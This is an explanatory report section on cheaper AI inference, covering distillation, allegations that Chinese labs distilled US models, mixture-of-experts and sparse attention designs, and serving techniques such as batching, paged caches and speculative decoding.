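Quantisation stores the same parameters in fewer bits. A developer can also train a model with fewer parameters, often by distillation, in which a large model (the teacher) helps train a smaller one (the student). A student with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth of the memory and arithmetic per token of a dense teacher with 70 billion, and this saving also applies on a personal computer.

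### Two ways to learn from a teacher

To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Ordinary training raises the probability of the one token that actually came next. In the older form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for each token, which training tries to minimise, as:

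loss = −τ² × Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's. Both models divide their raw scores by the temperature τ before turning them into probabilities, so a higher τ gives unlikely tokens more weight. The researchers got the best students with τ = 1.

Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to three possible next words. The student's loss is lowest when it assigns the same probabilities. Ordinary training on a text that continues with the first word would push the student towards 100% for that word, and the student would have to train on many similar texts to learn that the second word is a reasonable alternative.

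This method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, which usually means having the teacher's weights. In its simplest form, it also needs both models to share a vocabulary.

In the other form, the teacher writes answers and the developer trains the student on them as ordinary text. The text can include reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, which give the student worked solutions to imitate. Because this method needs only text, a developer can use it through a paid interface without knowing the teacher's weights, vocabulary or size. The provider can hide the reasoning traces, but it still has to give paying customers the answers.

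### When a teacher beats more text

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They then fitted an equation for the student's loss, which in outline is:

student's loss = teacher's loss + a gap that shrinks with the student's size and training text

The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Past a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap, and it depends partly on how much better the teacher learns than the student. A developer therefore can't assume the best model available is the best teacher for a small one.

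Distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists and the budget for training the student is modest. Ordinary training catches up with enough text or computing, though larger students need more of it. If a developer must train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total computing.

The teacher also adds computation to each training run. Training takes roughly 6 operations per student parameter for each token, and running the teacher on the same token takes 2 per teacher parameter. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the computation, unless the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for several students. All this favours companies that already run a large model and want a range of smaller ones.

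The equation estimates how well a student model will predict web text after training to match a teacher's probabilities. It does not cover students trained on reasoning traces, the method DeepSeek used to produce the best-known distilled models.

### DeepSeek-R1's distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, together with six smaller models distilled from it. It had collected about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces, and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on them without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported these scores, in per cent:

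| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

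The 7-billion-parameter student model roughly matched GPT-4o on science questions and beat it on mathematics and programming. However, the student used many more tokens because it worked through a long chain of reasoning, which GPT-4o did not.

The row for reinforcement learning only is the best evidence that the teacher mattered. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, but it scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled model. The distilled model still depended on reinforcement learning indirectly, because its teacher, R1, had learned to reason that way.

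The 32-billion-parameter student needs much less memory than R1 but a similar amount of computation, because R1 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. R1's weights take up about 670 GB at 8 bits, while the student's take up 16 GB at 4 bits.

### Other reasons small models improve

Small models also improve without a teacher model. Developers train them on far more text, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. They also filter that text more carefully and use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

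In practice these methods overlap with distillation. Microsoft trained Phi 4 largely on synthetic text, much of it written by GPT-4o, and reported that Phi 4 beat GPT-4o on science questions. Training on GPT-4o's text is partly distillation, but a model that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to surpass it, so Microsoft's data selection and later training probably mattered too. Reinforcement learning can also depend on a teacher. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, and that developers use models like Claude to write reinforcement learning tasks.

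This makes it hard to identify what caused the progress in 2026. For example, outsiders cannot tell how much of GPT-5.6 Luna's capability came from distillation from a teacher model. Among open-weight models, the 2-bit results in *Right On Q* suggest that the training method can matter more than doubling the number of parameters.

### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tries to measure the combined effect of all these improvements. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A 7-billion-parameter model that performs like a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the 2024 paper fitted a trend to 29 open base models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.

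That is a twelvefold rise each year. *The Price of Progress* estimates that algorithms make inference cheaper at about a quarter of that rate. The two rates can differ because a model with fewer parameters may write longer answers, which offsets some of the savings.

The density trend also depends on what the tests measure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, on their recall of facts. It fitted this equation:

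score = constant + β₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ × months since January 2024

A tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 14.9 points. If density on this test had doubled every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size would have gained about 15 points a year. They gained 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to the study, density has risen on reasoning benchmarks, and developers have found ways to make models reason with fewer parameters but not to store more facts per parameter.

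Narrow tuning could also inflate the trend, because the density estimate relies on widely used benchmarks. In 2024 Scale AI, a training-data company, wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Mistral and Phi families showed the clearest signs of overfitting. If tenfold more parameters add 15 points on a test, 8 points gained from overfitting would make a model look 3.4 times as dense as it is. But such tuning gives a limited boost, so it could not by itself sustain a twelvefold rise every year. The doubling time is therefore a plausible measure of progress on reasoning tests, though probably somewhat too short, and a poor guide to other abilities.

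### Where small models still fall behind

A model with a tenth of the parameters scores about 15 points lower on the test of factual recall. Even if the measured rate of improvement is accurate, small models would need more than nine years to make up the difference, compared with about one year if the densing law applied to facts. A user can supply the missing facts by giving the model documents or a search tool, but the model then has to process more text and store a larger KV cache.

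The student models distilled from R1 fell further behind it on some tests than on others. The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only 57% on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is harder, and it uses problems from recent programming contests so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. The drop reflects both the difficulty of the problems and their unfamiliarity.

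DeepSeek's benchmarks consist of separate questions, so they are weak evidence of how well a model handles long tasks, where small differences in reliability compound. If every step has to succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that gets 95% right does so 0.6% of the time. Agents that correct their errors narrow the gap, but scores on short questions can fail to show it at all.

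### When a smaller model pays for itself

Distillation costs money once and saves money on every later token. If the teacher and the student need the same number of tokens for a job, then:

break-even volume = one-off cost ÷ (teacher's cost per token − student's cost per token)

Suppose a company buys 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each from an open-weight teacher whose licence allows distillation, at $2 per million tokens. The text costs $8,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for two passes over this text takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 1,080 hours, which would cost roughly $2,200 at $2 an hour. If staff, testing and failed runs add $90,000, the total is about $100,000.

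If the student costs 40 cents per million tokens, the company saves $1.60 per million and breaks even after about 63 billion tokens. At 15,000 output tokens per coding session, that is about 4.2 million sessions. A provider handling 100,000 sessions a day would recover its money in six weeks. A firm with 1,000 a day would need more than 11 years, and by then someone else would almost certainly be selling the same capability for less.

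Once a developer has paid to distill a student model and published it, anyone with a suitable machine can download it without paying that one-off cost, so it can be worthwhile even for light use.

### The dispute over copying closed models

Developers routinely distil their own models, but training on the output of a competitor's closed model without permission is disputed. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced the activity to these companies through network addresses, details of the requests and, in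 some cases, evidence from other companies.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes much larger claims. It attributes campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The number of exchanges is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1. The comparison is loose because not every exchange makes a useful training example, and Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for its own research.

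Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. OpenAI's evidence supports that accusation better than it explains Kimi K3, the model Moonshot launched on 16 July. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI*, requests peaked at up to 16,000 on 24 and 25 July, too late to have shaped the model at its launch. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same group. It also said nobody had broken into its systems or read stored chats.

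US agencies support the companies' claims. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of their work. It alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But the advisory contains little evidence, and some details don't fit. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after the original R1. The agencies may mean later versions of the DeepSeek models.

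DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February allegations when TechInformed reported on them. After K3's launch, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations as lacking evidence and legal backing, and said American companies distil Chinese models too. Its statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, also argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. Timing does limit what Fable 5 could have contributed to K3, because Anthropic published Fable 5's system card only five weeks before K3's launch. That was enough time for a late round of training on Claude's answers, but hardly enough to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

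The charge of a double standard has some support. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. However, Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, and neither example involves the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges.

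Outsiders can verify much less about distillation than the exchange counts suggest. SCSP, an American policy group concerned about Chinese distillation, stresses in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the counts come from providers and have not been independently verified. The report adds that benchmark scores cannot distinguish a developer's own progress from gains due to distillation. When Moonshot released K3, researchers quoted in Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's president said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's output, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

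Tests of the model itself give outsiders better evidence. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study in which K3 predicted passages of Claude's reasoning unusually well, and some passages were up to a million times easier to extract from K3 than from the next closest model. If the result holds up, K3 very probably learned from Claude's text, but the result does not show who collected the text or how. Reports that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude are much weaker evidence, because the public web is full of Claude's answers.

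Providers have responded with identity checks, tools that detect coordinated use, shared warnings and ways of making reasoning harder to collect. The US agencies also recommend subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its early measures cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Nobody outside the company has confirmed those figures. The measures do little about conversations that ordinary customers or resellers have already saved and sold.

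### From a closed interface to a private machine

Banning an account does not recover the model outputs its owner has already collected. If a developer trains a student model on those outputs and publishes the weights, part of the closed model's ability becomes available to people who have never used the provider's service. Anthropic argues that its safeguards do not transfer with the abilities. The student model's developer can add its own safeguards, but the original provider has no control over them.

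Most personal computers could not run a model as large as Kimi K3. But developers can in turn use an open-weight model as a teacher for smaller ones, and its published weights let them compute the full output probabilities that a paid interface does not provide. The smaller model can come out as soon as the larger one, as when DeepSeek released the 671-billion-parameter R1 and its 1.5-billion-parameter student on the same day.

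## Sparsity: using only part of the model for each token

A distilled model is cheaper to run because it has fewer parameters. A sparse model can be very large but uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. This saves arithmetic and memory reads, but the machine still has to store the whole model. Developers can also make attention sparse, so the model reads only part of the earlier text for each new token.

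### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention relates a token to the earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then processes the token by itself. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

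DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two V4 models, V4-Pro, has 61 layers. Each has 384 experts to choose from and one shared expert that processes every token. In most layers, a token goes through these steps:

1. The router calculates a score for each of the 384 experts.
2. The layer selects the six experts with the highest scores.
3. These six and the shared expert each process the token.
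4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores:

output = shared expert's output + Σ (score × expert's output)

The sum runs over the six selected experts. The next layer makes a new selection from its own 384. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, because the router learns its choices during training. (The first three layers instead use a fixed rule that depends only on which token it is.)

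Each expert in V4-Pro consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters in total. With 385 experts in each layer, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. Each token passes through only seven experts per layer, which use 28 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and the other parts of the model bring the total used for each token to 49 billion.

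### Total and active parameters

A model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs. The active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, account for most of the arithmetic and, with a single user, most of the data read from memory.

The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which Mistral rounds to 1 trillion. The preview version has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At exactly 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 525 GB, but the chip reads only about 25 GB per token for one user. For a dense model of the same size, it would have to read all 525 GB.

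| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 32 billion | 32 billion | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | 60 GB | 3 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 525 GB | 24.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 24.5 GB |

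Real files are larger. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* lists the 4-bit version of Large 4 at about 610 GB. The scaling factors that a 4-bit format needs would bring the file to about 590 GB, and Mistral probably keeps some parts at higher precision. Lautier also gives a slightly higher count of active parameters, 52 billion.

### Which machines benefit

Mistral recommends four B200 or B300 chips for Large 4. Four B200s have 720 GB of memory, which leaves about 110 GB for KV caches.

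A personal computer can also benefit if its processors share one large memory. At 4 bits, a machine with 768 GB of memory, read at 800 GB per second, would generate at most 33 tokens per second with Large 4, compared with 1.5 for a dense model of the same size. Memory capacity is the obstacle, and Lautier notes that even a Mac Studio with 512 GB cannot hold the official version. Two-bit copies of 302 to 378 GB would fit, but nobody has published measurements of how much accuracy they lose.

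A fast graphics card with 32 GB of memory is a poor fit for this design. Suppose the card reads its own memory at 1,800 GB per second but receives data from the computer's main memory at only 64 GB per second. It has room for the 25 GB that one token uses, but the next token will need different experts. In V4-Pro, about half of the active weights are the same for every token and could stay on the card. The other 12 GB are the six experts selected in each layer. Fetching them from main memory takes 0.19 seconds, which limits the model to about 5 tokens per second. The same card could hold the dense 32-billion-parameter model, which takes up 18 GB, and run it at up to 100 tokens per second. Keeping frequently used experts on the card or letting the main processor run the experts itself would help the sparse model, but the computer would still need hundreds of gigabytes of main memory.

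Smaller mixtures of experts fit on more machines. Mistral Small 4 has 128 experts per layer and uses four of them for each token. At 4.5 bits per parameter it takes up 67 GB, so it fits in a laptop with 128 GB of shared memory but not on the 32 GB card. Mistral's smallest models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, are dense (Mistral, 2025).

### How the saving shrinks with more users

When a host processes many users' tokens together, different tokens select different experts. If they choose evenly and independently, the share of V4-Pro's selectable experts that a step has to read is:

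share = 1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 384)^users

The table applies this to V4-Pro at 4 bits and compares it with a dense model of the same total size, which always reads everything:

| Users | Share of experts read | Weights read per step | Reduction in reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 25 GB | 32× |
| 8 | 12% | 104 GB | 7.6× |
| 32 | 40% | 319 GB | 2.5× |
| 128 | 87% | 683 GB | 1.2× |
| 512 | over 99.9% | 786 GB | none |

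If tokens go to certain experts more often than others, the share rises more slowly. The saving in arithmetic stays the same, because each token still uses only 49 billion parameters. A busy host therefore saves mostly on arithmetic, while a single user benefits mostly from fewer memory reads.

A large sparse model also needs more users to be economical. With hundreds of users, V4-Pro reads about 32 times as many bytes per step as a dense model with 49 billion parameters, so it needs about 32 times as many users to read as few bytes per user. Hosts with a lot of traffic can reach that number. In Epoch AI's model of a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6, reading all 500 GB of weights takes only 0.87 milliseconds per step.

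### Balancing and communication

A host spreads the experts over many chips, and a step finishes only when the busiest chip does. If one chip's experts receive twice the average number of tokens, the other chips spend up to half the time waiting.

DeepSeek tries to prevent this during training by adding a correction to each expert's score. After each training step, it raises the correction for underused experts and lowers it for overused ones. The correction affects only which experts the layer selects, while the original scores still determine how much each result counts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that also takes images and uses separate corrections for each type of input, because text and images tend to activate different experts.

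Routing can also make training unstable. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's training error to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to select experts using a slightly older copy of the weights. This made training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump.

Moving tokens between chips can also limit speed. For each selected expert, V4-Pro sends 7,168 one-byte numbers and receives 7,168 two-byte numbers, about 21.5 kilobytes. Over six experts and 61 layers, that can reach 7.9 megabytes per token. An expert performs 6,144 arithmetic operations for every byte sent or received. A link of 900 GB per second, the speed inside Nvidia's racks, can therefore carry enough data for about 5,500 trillion operations per second, far more than an H200 performs. At 50 GB per second, a typical speed between servers, it can carry enough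 for only about 310 trillion, less than a third of the H200's 16-bit speed.

Hosts can hide much of this delay by sending one group of tokens while the chips compute another. DeepSeek reports that its software for this ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast when quick replies mattered most. But when Epoch AI fitted its model to real test runs, it still found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step from communication, uneven routing and software overhead, almost six times as long as reading the weights should take. A personal computer that keeps the whole model in one memory avoids the traffic between chips.

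### Sparse attention and smaller KV caches

A mixture of experts does not shrink the KV cache. Ordinary attention rereads the whole cache for each new token, so its work per token grows in proportion to the length of the text, and its total work grows with the square of the length.

One remedy is to store less for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. Its cache takes about 33 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, compared with 328 for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, according to Epoch AI. The chip does three to four times as much arithmetic for attention during decode, but this is usually worthwhile because memory bandwidth is the bottleneck in that phase.

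DeepSeek-V4 also merges tokens and skips most of the result. Its layers alternate between two designs:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. A small indexer scores the entries, and the layer reads only the best 1,024 in V4-Pro.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

Both designs also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. In a text of a million tokens, a sparse layer stores 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while a heavily compressed layer stores and reads about 7,800. The sparse layer's work still grows with the length of the text because its indexer scores every stored entry, but the indexer uses short 4-bit keys.

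DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much KV cache as its predecessor, V3.2, which already used sparse attention. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much cache as V3.2.

V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, goes further by sharing entries between layers. Only four of its 40 layers store entries that grow with the text, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. An entry has 512 numbers at 4 bits, which take 288 bytes including their scales, and an index key of 68 bytes. The published size follows from this:

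(3 × ½ + 1) × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

A million tokens therefore take up 0.89 GB, plus a small fixed-size cache for the latest tokens. Llama 3 70B would need 328 GB. DeepSeek calculates that lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises V4.1-Flash's arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter. Prefill also takes less computation, because most of the prompt passes through only the first 20 layers. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode.

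The savings follow from the design, but their effect on quality is harder to judge. These are DeepSeek's own scores for the models before their final training:

| Model | LongBench-V2 (long documents) | SimpleQA Verified (facts) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 44.7 | 30.1 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| V4.1-Flash | 45.2 | 42.3 | 74.1 | 79.4 |
| V4-Pro | 51.5 | 55.2 | 73.5 | 76.8 |

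V4.1-Flash trails V4-Pro by 6 points on long documents and 13 on facts, although DeepSeek describes it as fully on par with its predecessors. The gap in facts fits the earlier finding that factual recall depends on size, since V4.1-Flash has about a third of V4-Pro's parameters, not counting a separate set of lookup tables. On long documents, V4.1-Flash barely beats V4-Flash, which has half as many parameters. Heavier compression could be the reason, but the models also differ in their training data and other design choices. DeepSeek reports that storing the cache in 4 bits caused only a marginal loss.

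### Why removing individual weights saves less

Pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the ones that seem to matter least. Zeroing half the weights would in theory halve the memory and arithmetic a model needs, but the zeros are scattered through the matrices. Chips multiply weights in blocks, so a block with a few zeros takes as long as a full one. A mixture of experts avoids this problem because it skips whole matrices.

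A file that leaves out the zeros has to record where the remaining weights belong. Marking each position takes one bit. If half the weights are removed from a 4-bit model, the file averages 2 + 1 = 3 bits per original weight, so it shrinks by a quarter instead of a half.

Nvidia's chips can exploit a pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The H200's highest advertised speed depends on this pattern, which doubles the rate of arithmetic, but arithmetic is rarely the bottleneck for a single user. Storing two 4-bit weights and their positions takes 12 bits instead of the 16 needed for all four, so one user's speed rises by at most a third, about as much as from rounding the weights to 3 bits. A busy host could gain more, but the pattern does not speed up attention. It can also reduce accuracy, because it removes two weights from every group of four even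 where three of them matter. Further training can restore some of the lost accuracy, but it adds to the cost.

### Are sparse models better value?

Hosted prices suggest that sparse models are better value than dense ones, except for the simplest work. In *The Price of Progress*, dense open-weight models offered the best value only at the lowest GPQA scores, and their scores levelled off at about 60%. The researchers suggest that experts may need a minimum size to be useful, and that routing, load balancing and communication make sparse models less efficient at small scale.

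That comparison cannot separate the effect of sparsity from those of newer data and training methods, which can be large. Before final training, DeepSeek's V4-Flash beat its V3.2 on most tests with about a third as many active parameters and less than half as many in total. Both models are mixtures of experts that use about 5% of their parameters per token, so greater sparsity cannot explain the gain.

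Prices are also only a rough guide to what a design costs to run. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4 both have about a trillion parameters, but Moonshot charged $4.00 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while Mistral charges $2.10 for Large 4. A proper test would require training a dense and a sparse model on the same data with the same amount of computing, then serving both on the same chips.

Even if such a test gave a clear result, someone buying a computer would still have to consider the cost of memory. A host spreads the cost of 610 GB of memory across hundreds of users, but the owner of a private machine pays for all of it. A small dense model can therefore be better value at home even when a large sparse one is cheaper per token online.

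## Serving many users at once

Batching, which lets users share each read of the model's weights from memory, is the main reason a hosted token costs so much less than a token from a chip that serves one person. Hosts also use other techniques to keep the batch full, avoid repeated work and use idle arithmetic units.

### How much batching saves

At each decode step, the chip reads the weights once and every user's KV cache once, then produces one token for each user. For a dense model with B users:

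tokens per second ≈ B × bandwidth ÷ (weights + B × KV cache per user)

Take the model with 64 GB of weights on an H200, which reads 4,800 GB per second, and give each user a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, or 1 GB of cache. The last column assumes that the chip rents for $2 an hour:

| Users | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
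| 1 | 74 | 74 | $7.52 |
| 8 | 533 | 67 | $1.04 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 50 | $0.35 |
| 77 | 2,621 | 34 | $0.21 |

Eight users together get seven times as many tokens per second as one user alone, and each loses only a tenth of their speed. The gain from each added user then shrinks, because every user has a separate cache and the chip spends more and more of its time reading these caches. The total cannot exceed 4,800 ÷ 1, or 4,800 tokens per second, however many users there are.

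Memory runs out at 77 users, when the weights and caches fill the chip's 141 GB. A host that promises each user 50 tokens per second can serve only 32. At 77 users, reading the data takes 29 milliseconds and calculating the tokens takes about 5, so arithmetic is not yet a limit. Long conversations sharply reduce the benefit of sharing the chip. With conversations of 32,000 tokens, only nine users fit, and together they get about 310 tokens per second.

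The formula assumes that all conversations are equally long and that the chip reaches its full bandwidth, and it leaves out prefill and the traffic between chips. It is least accurate for a single user on fast hardware. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* puts the ceiling for GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at about 3,000 tokens per second on eight B200s at 4 bits. The best result with conventional software was 256, because starting and synchronising thousands of small jobs takes longer than reading the weights. TileRT, a program that compiles the whole decode phase into one continuous job, reached 494 even at 8 bits, but it can serve only one request at a time.

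Speed and cost also trade off in real tests. In one InferenceX configuration, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per chip from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so a tenfold gain in speed made each token about 30 times as expensive. Providers sell faster service at a higher price. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 times as fast as the normal service and cost 6 to 12 times as much.

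### Keeping the batch full

In the simplest kind of batching, the host starts a group of requests together and waits for all of them to finish before starting the next group. Suppose 31 of 32 users want 500 tokens and one wants 2,000. For three-quarters of the steps, the chip reads all the weights for a single user. The formula gives an average output of 577 tokens per second instead of 1,600.

Continuous batching removes this waste. After every step, the host drops finished requests and admits new ones from the queue. In the example, this makes the chip 2.8 times as productive. The gain depends on the traffic and disappears if all answers are equally long or no requests are waiting.

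The chip has to read each new prompt before it can answer. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source serving program, describes how one long prompt can take up all the chip's capacity for several steps in a row while short requests wait. It addresses this by limiting how many tokens of one prompt the chip processes per step. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300 chips, a limit of 512 tokens raised total throughput by up to 93% and made replies about 2.3 times as fast for the slower users. However, the person who sent the long prompt waits longer for the first word of the reply.

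### Fitting more conversations into memory

A host does not know in advance how long a conversation will be, so early serving systems reserved a continuous block of memory for each one, large enough for the longest conversation allowed. If the H200 reserves 8.4 GB for each user, enough for 32,000 tokens, it can serve only nine users at once, even if each conversation needs 1 GB. The chip then produces about 590 tokens per second instead of 2,621.

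Paged memory, which vLLM's developers introduced in 2023, uses a method from operating systems. vLLM divides the cache memory into small pages of equal size, gives a conversation another page only when it needs one, and keeps a table of where each page is. Each conversation therefore wastes space only in its last, partly filled page. In the original tests, Kwon and colleagues reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems at the same response time.

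Paging is now standard, but newer models make it harder. DeepSeek V4 stores several kinds of cache entries of different sizes. vLLM at first kept them in 92 separate blocks of memory with padding between the blocks. Packing them together saved roughly 10% of the cache memory. Paging also doesn't add memory, so when all the conversations grow long at once, the host still has to move some of them out or make users wait.

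### Reusing text the model has already read

A host that keeps a conversation's KV cache between turns does not have to reprocess the whole history for every reply. In AgentX, an InferenceX test based on recorded coding sessions, the median session has 43 turns, and the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Over 96% of the input repeats earlier text, so reusing the cache leaves fewer than 6,000 new tokens to process.

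The new request has to match the stored text from the first token, since each cache entry depends on everything before it. Changing the date at the top of a prompt prevents the rest of the cache from being reused. Many users can share one copy of a common opening, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot.

The main difficulty is keeping all these caches until the next turn. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found in *AgentX* that B300 chips serving 384 sessions had 91% of the input ready in their own memory. B200s, which have less memory, had only 73% ready with 196 sessions and fetched almost 20% from the server's main memory. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* reports that adding main memory as a second store for one class of models raised output by 82% and cut the average time per request by 47%.

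Reuse fails when a request reaches a machine that does not have its cache. In a test of the model MiniMax M3, four chips each kept their own cache, and sessions often went to the wrong chip. The chips reused 28.8% of the input when 96% was possible, so they processed about 18 times as much text as necessary. With slightly more sessions, this arrangement produced 40% less output than one in which the chips worked on every request together.

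### Checking several guesses at once

Speculative decoding uses a chip's idle arithmetic units. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. This pass takes little longer than producing one token because the chip reads the large model's weights only once.

The standard acceptance rule ensures that the guesses do not change the large model's behaviour. Let q be the probability that the draft model gave to its guess and p the probability that the large model gives to the same token:

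chance of accepting the guess = the smaller of 1 and p ÷ q

If the large model rejects a guess, the program discards all the later ones. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability (p) than the draft model does (q), in proportion to p − q.

Suppose the large model gives three words probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the draft model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. When the draft model guesses the first word, the program always accepts it. It accepts guesses of the second word 62.5% of the time and guesses of the third half of the time. Accepted guesses therefore produce the three words in 50%, 25% and 5% of cases. In the remaining 20%, the program rejects the guess and picks the first word, the only one to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did. The totals are 70%, 25% and 5%, exactly the large model's probabilities.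 Some hosts loosen the rule to accept more guesses, and this match is then no longer guaranteed.

If each guess has the same chance a of being accepted, k guesses give on average:

tokens per pass = 1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

Better guesses produce more tokens per pass. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* describes a numerical bug that had lowered the acceptance rate to 57% in one run. A one-line fix raised it to 70%. With three guesses per pass, that would increase the output from 2.1 to 2.5 tokens.

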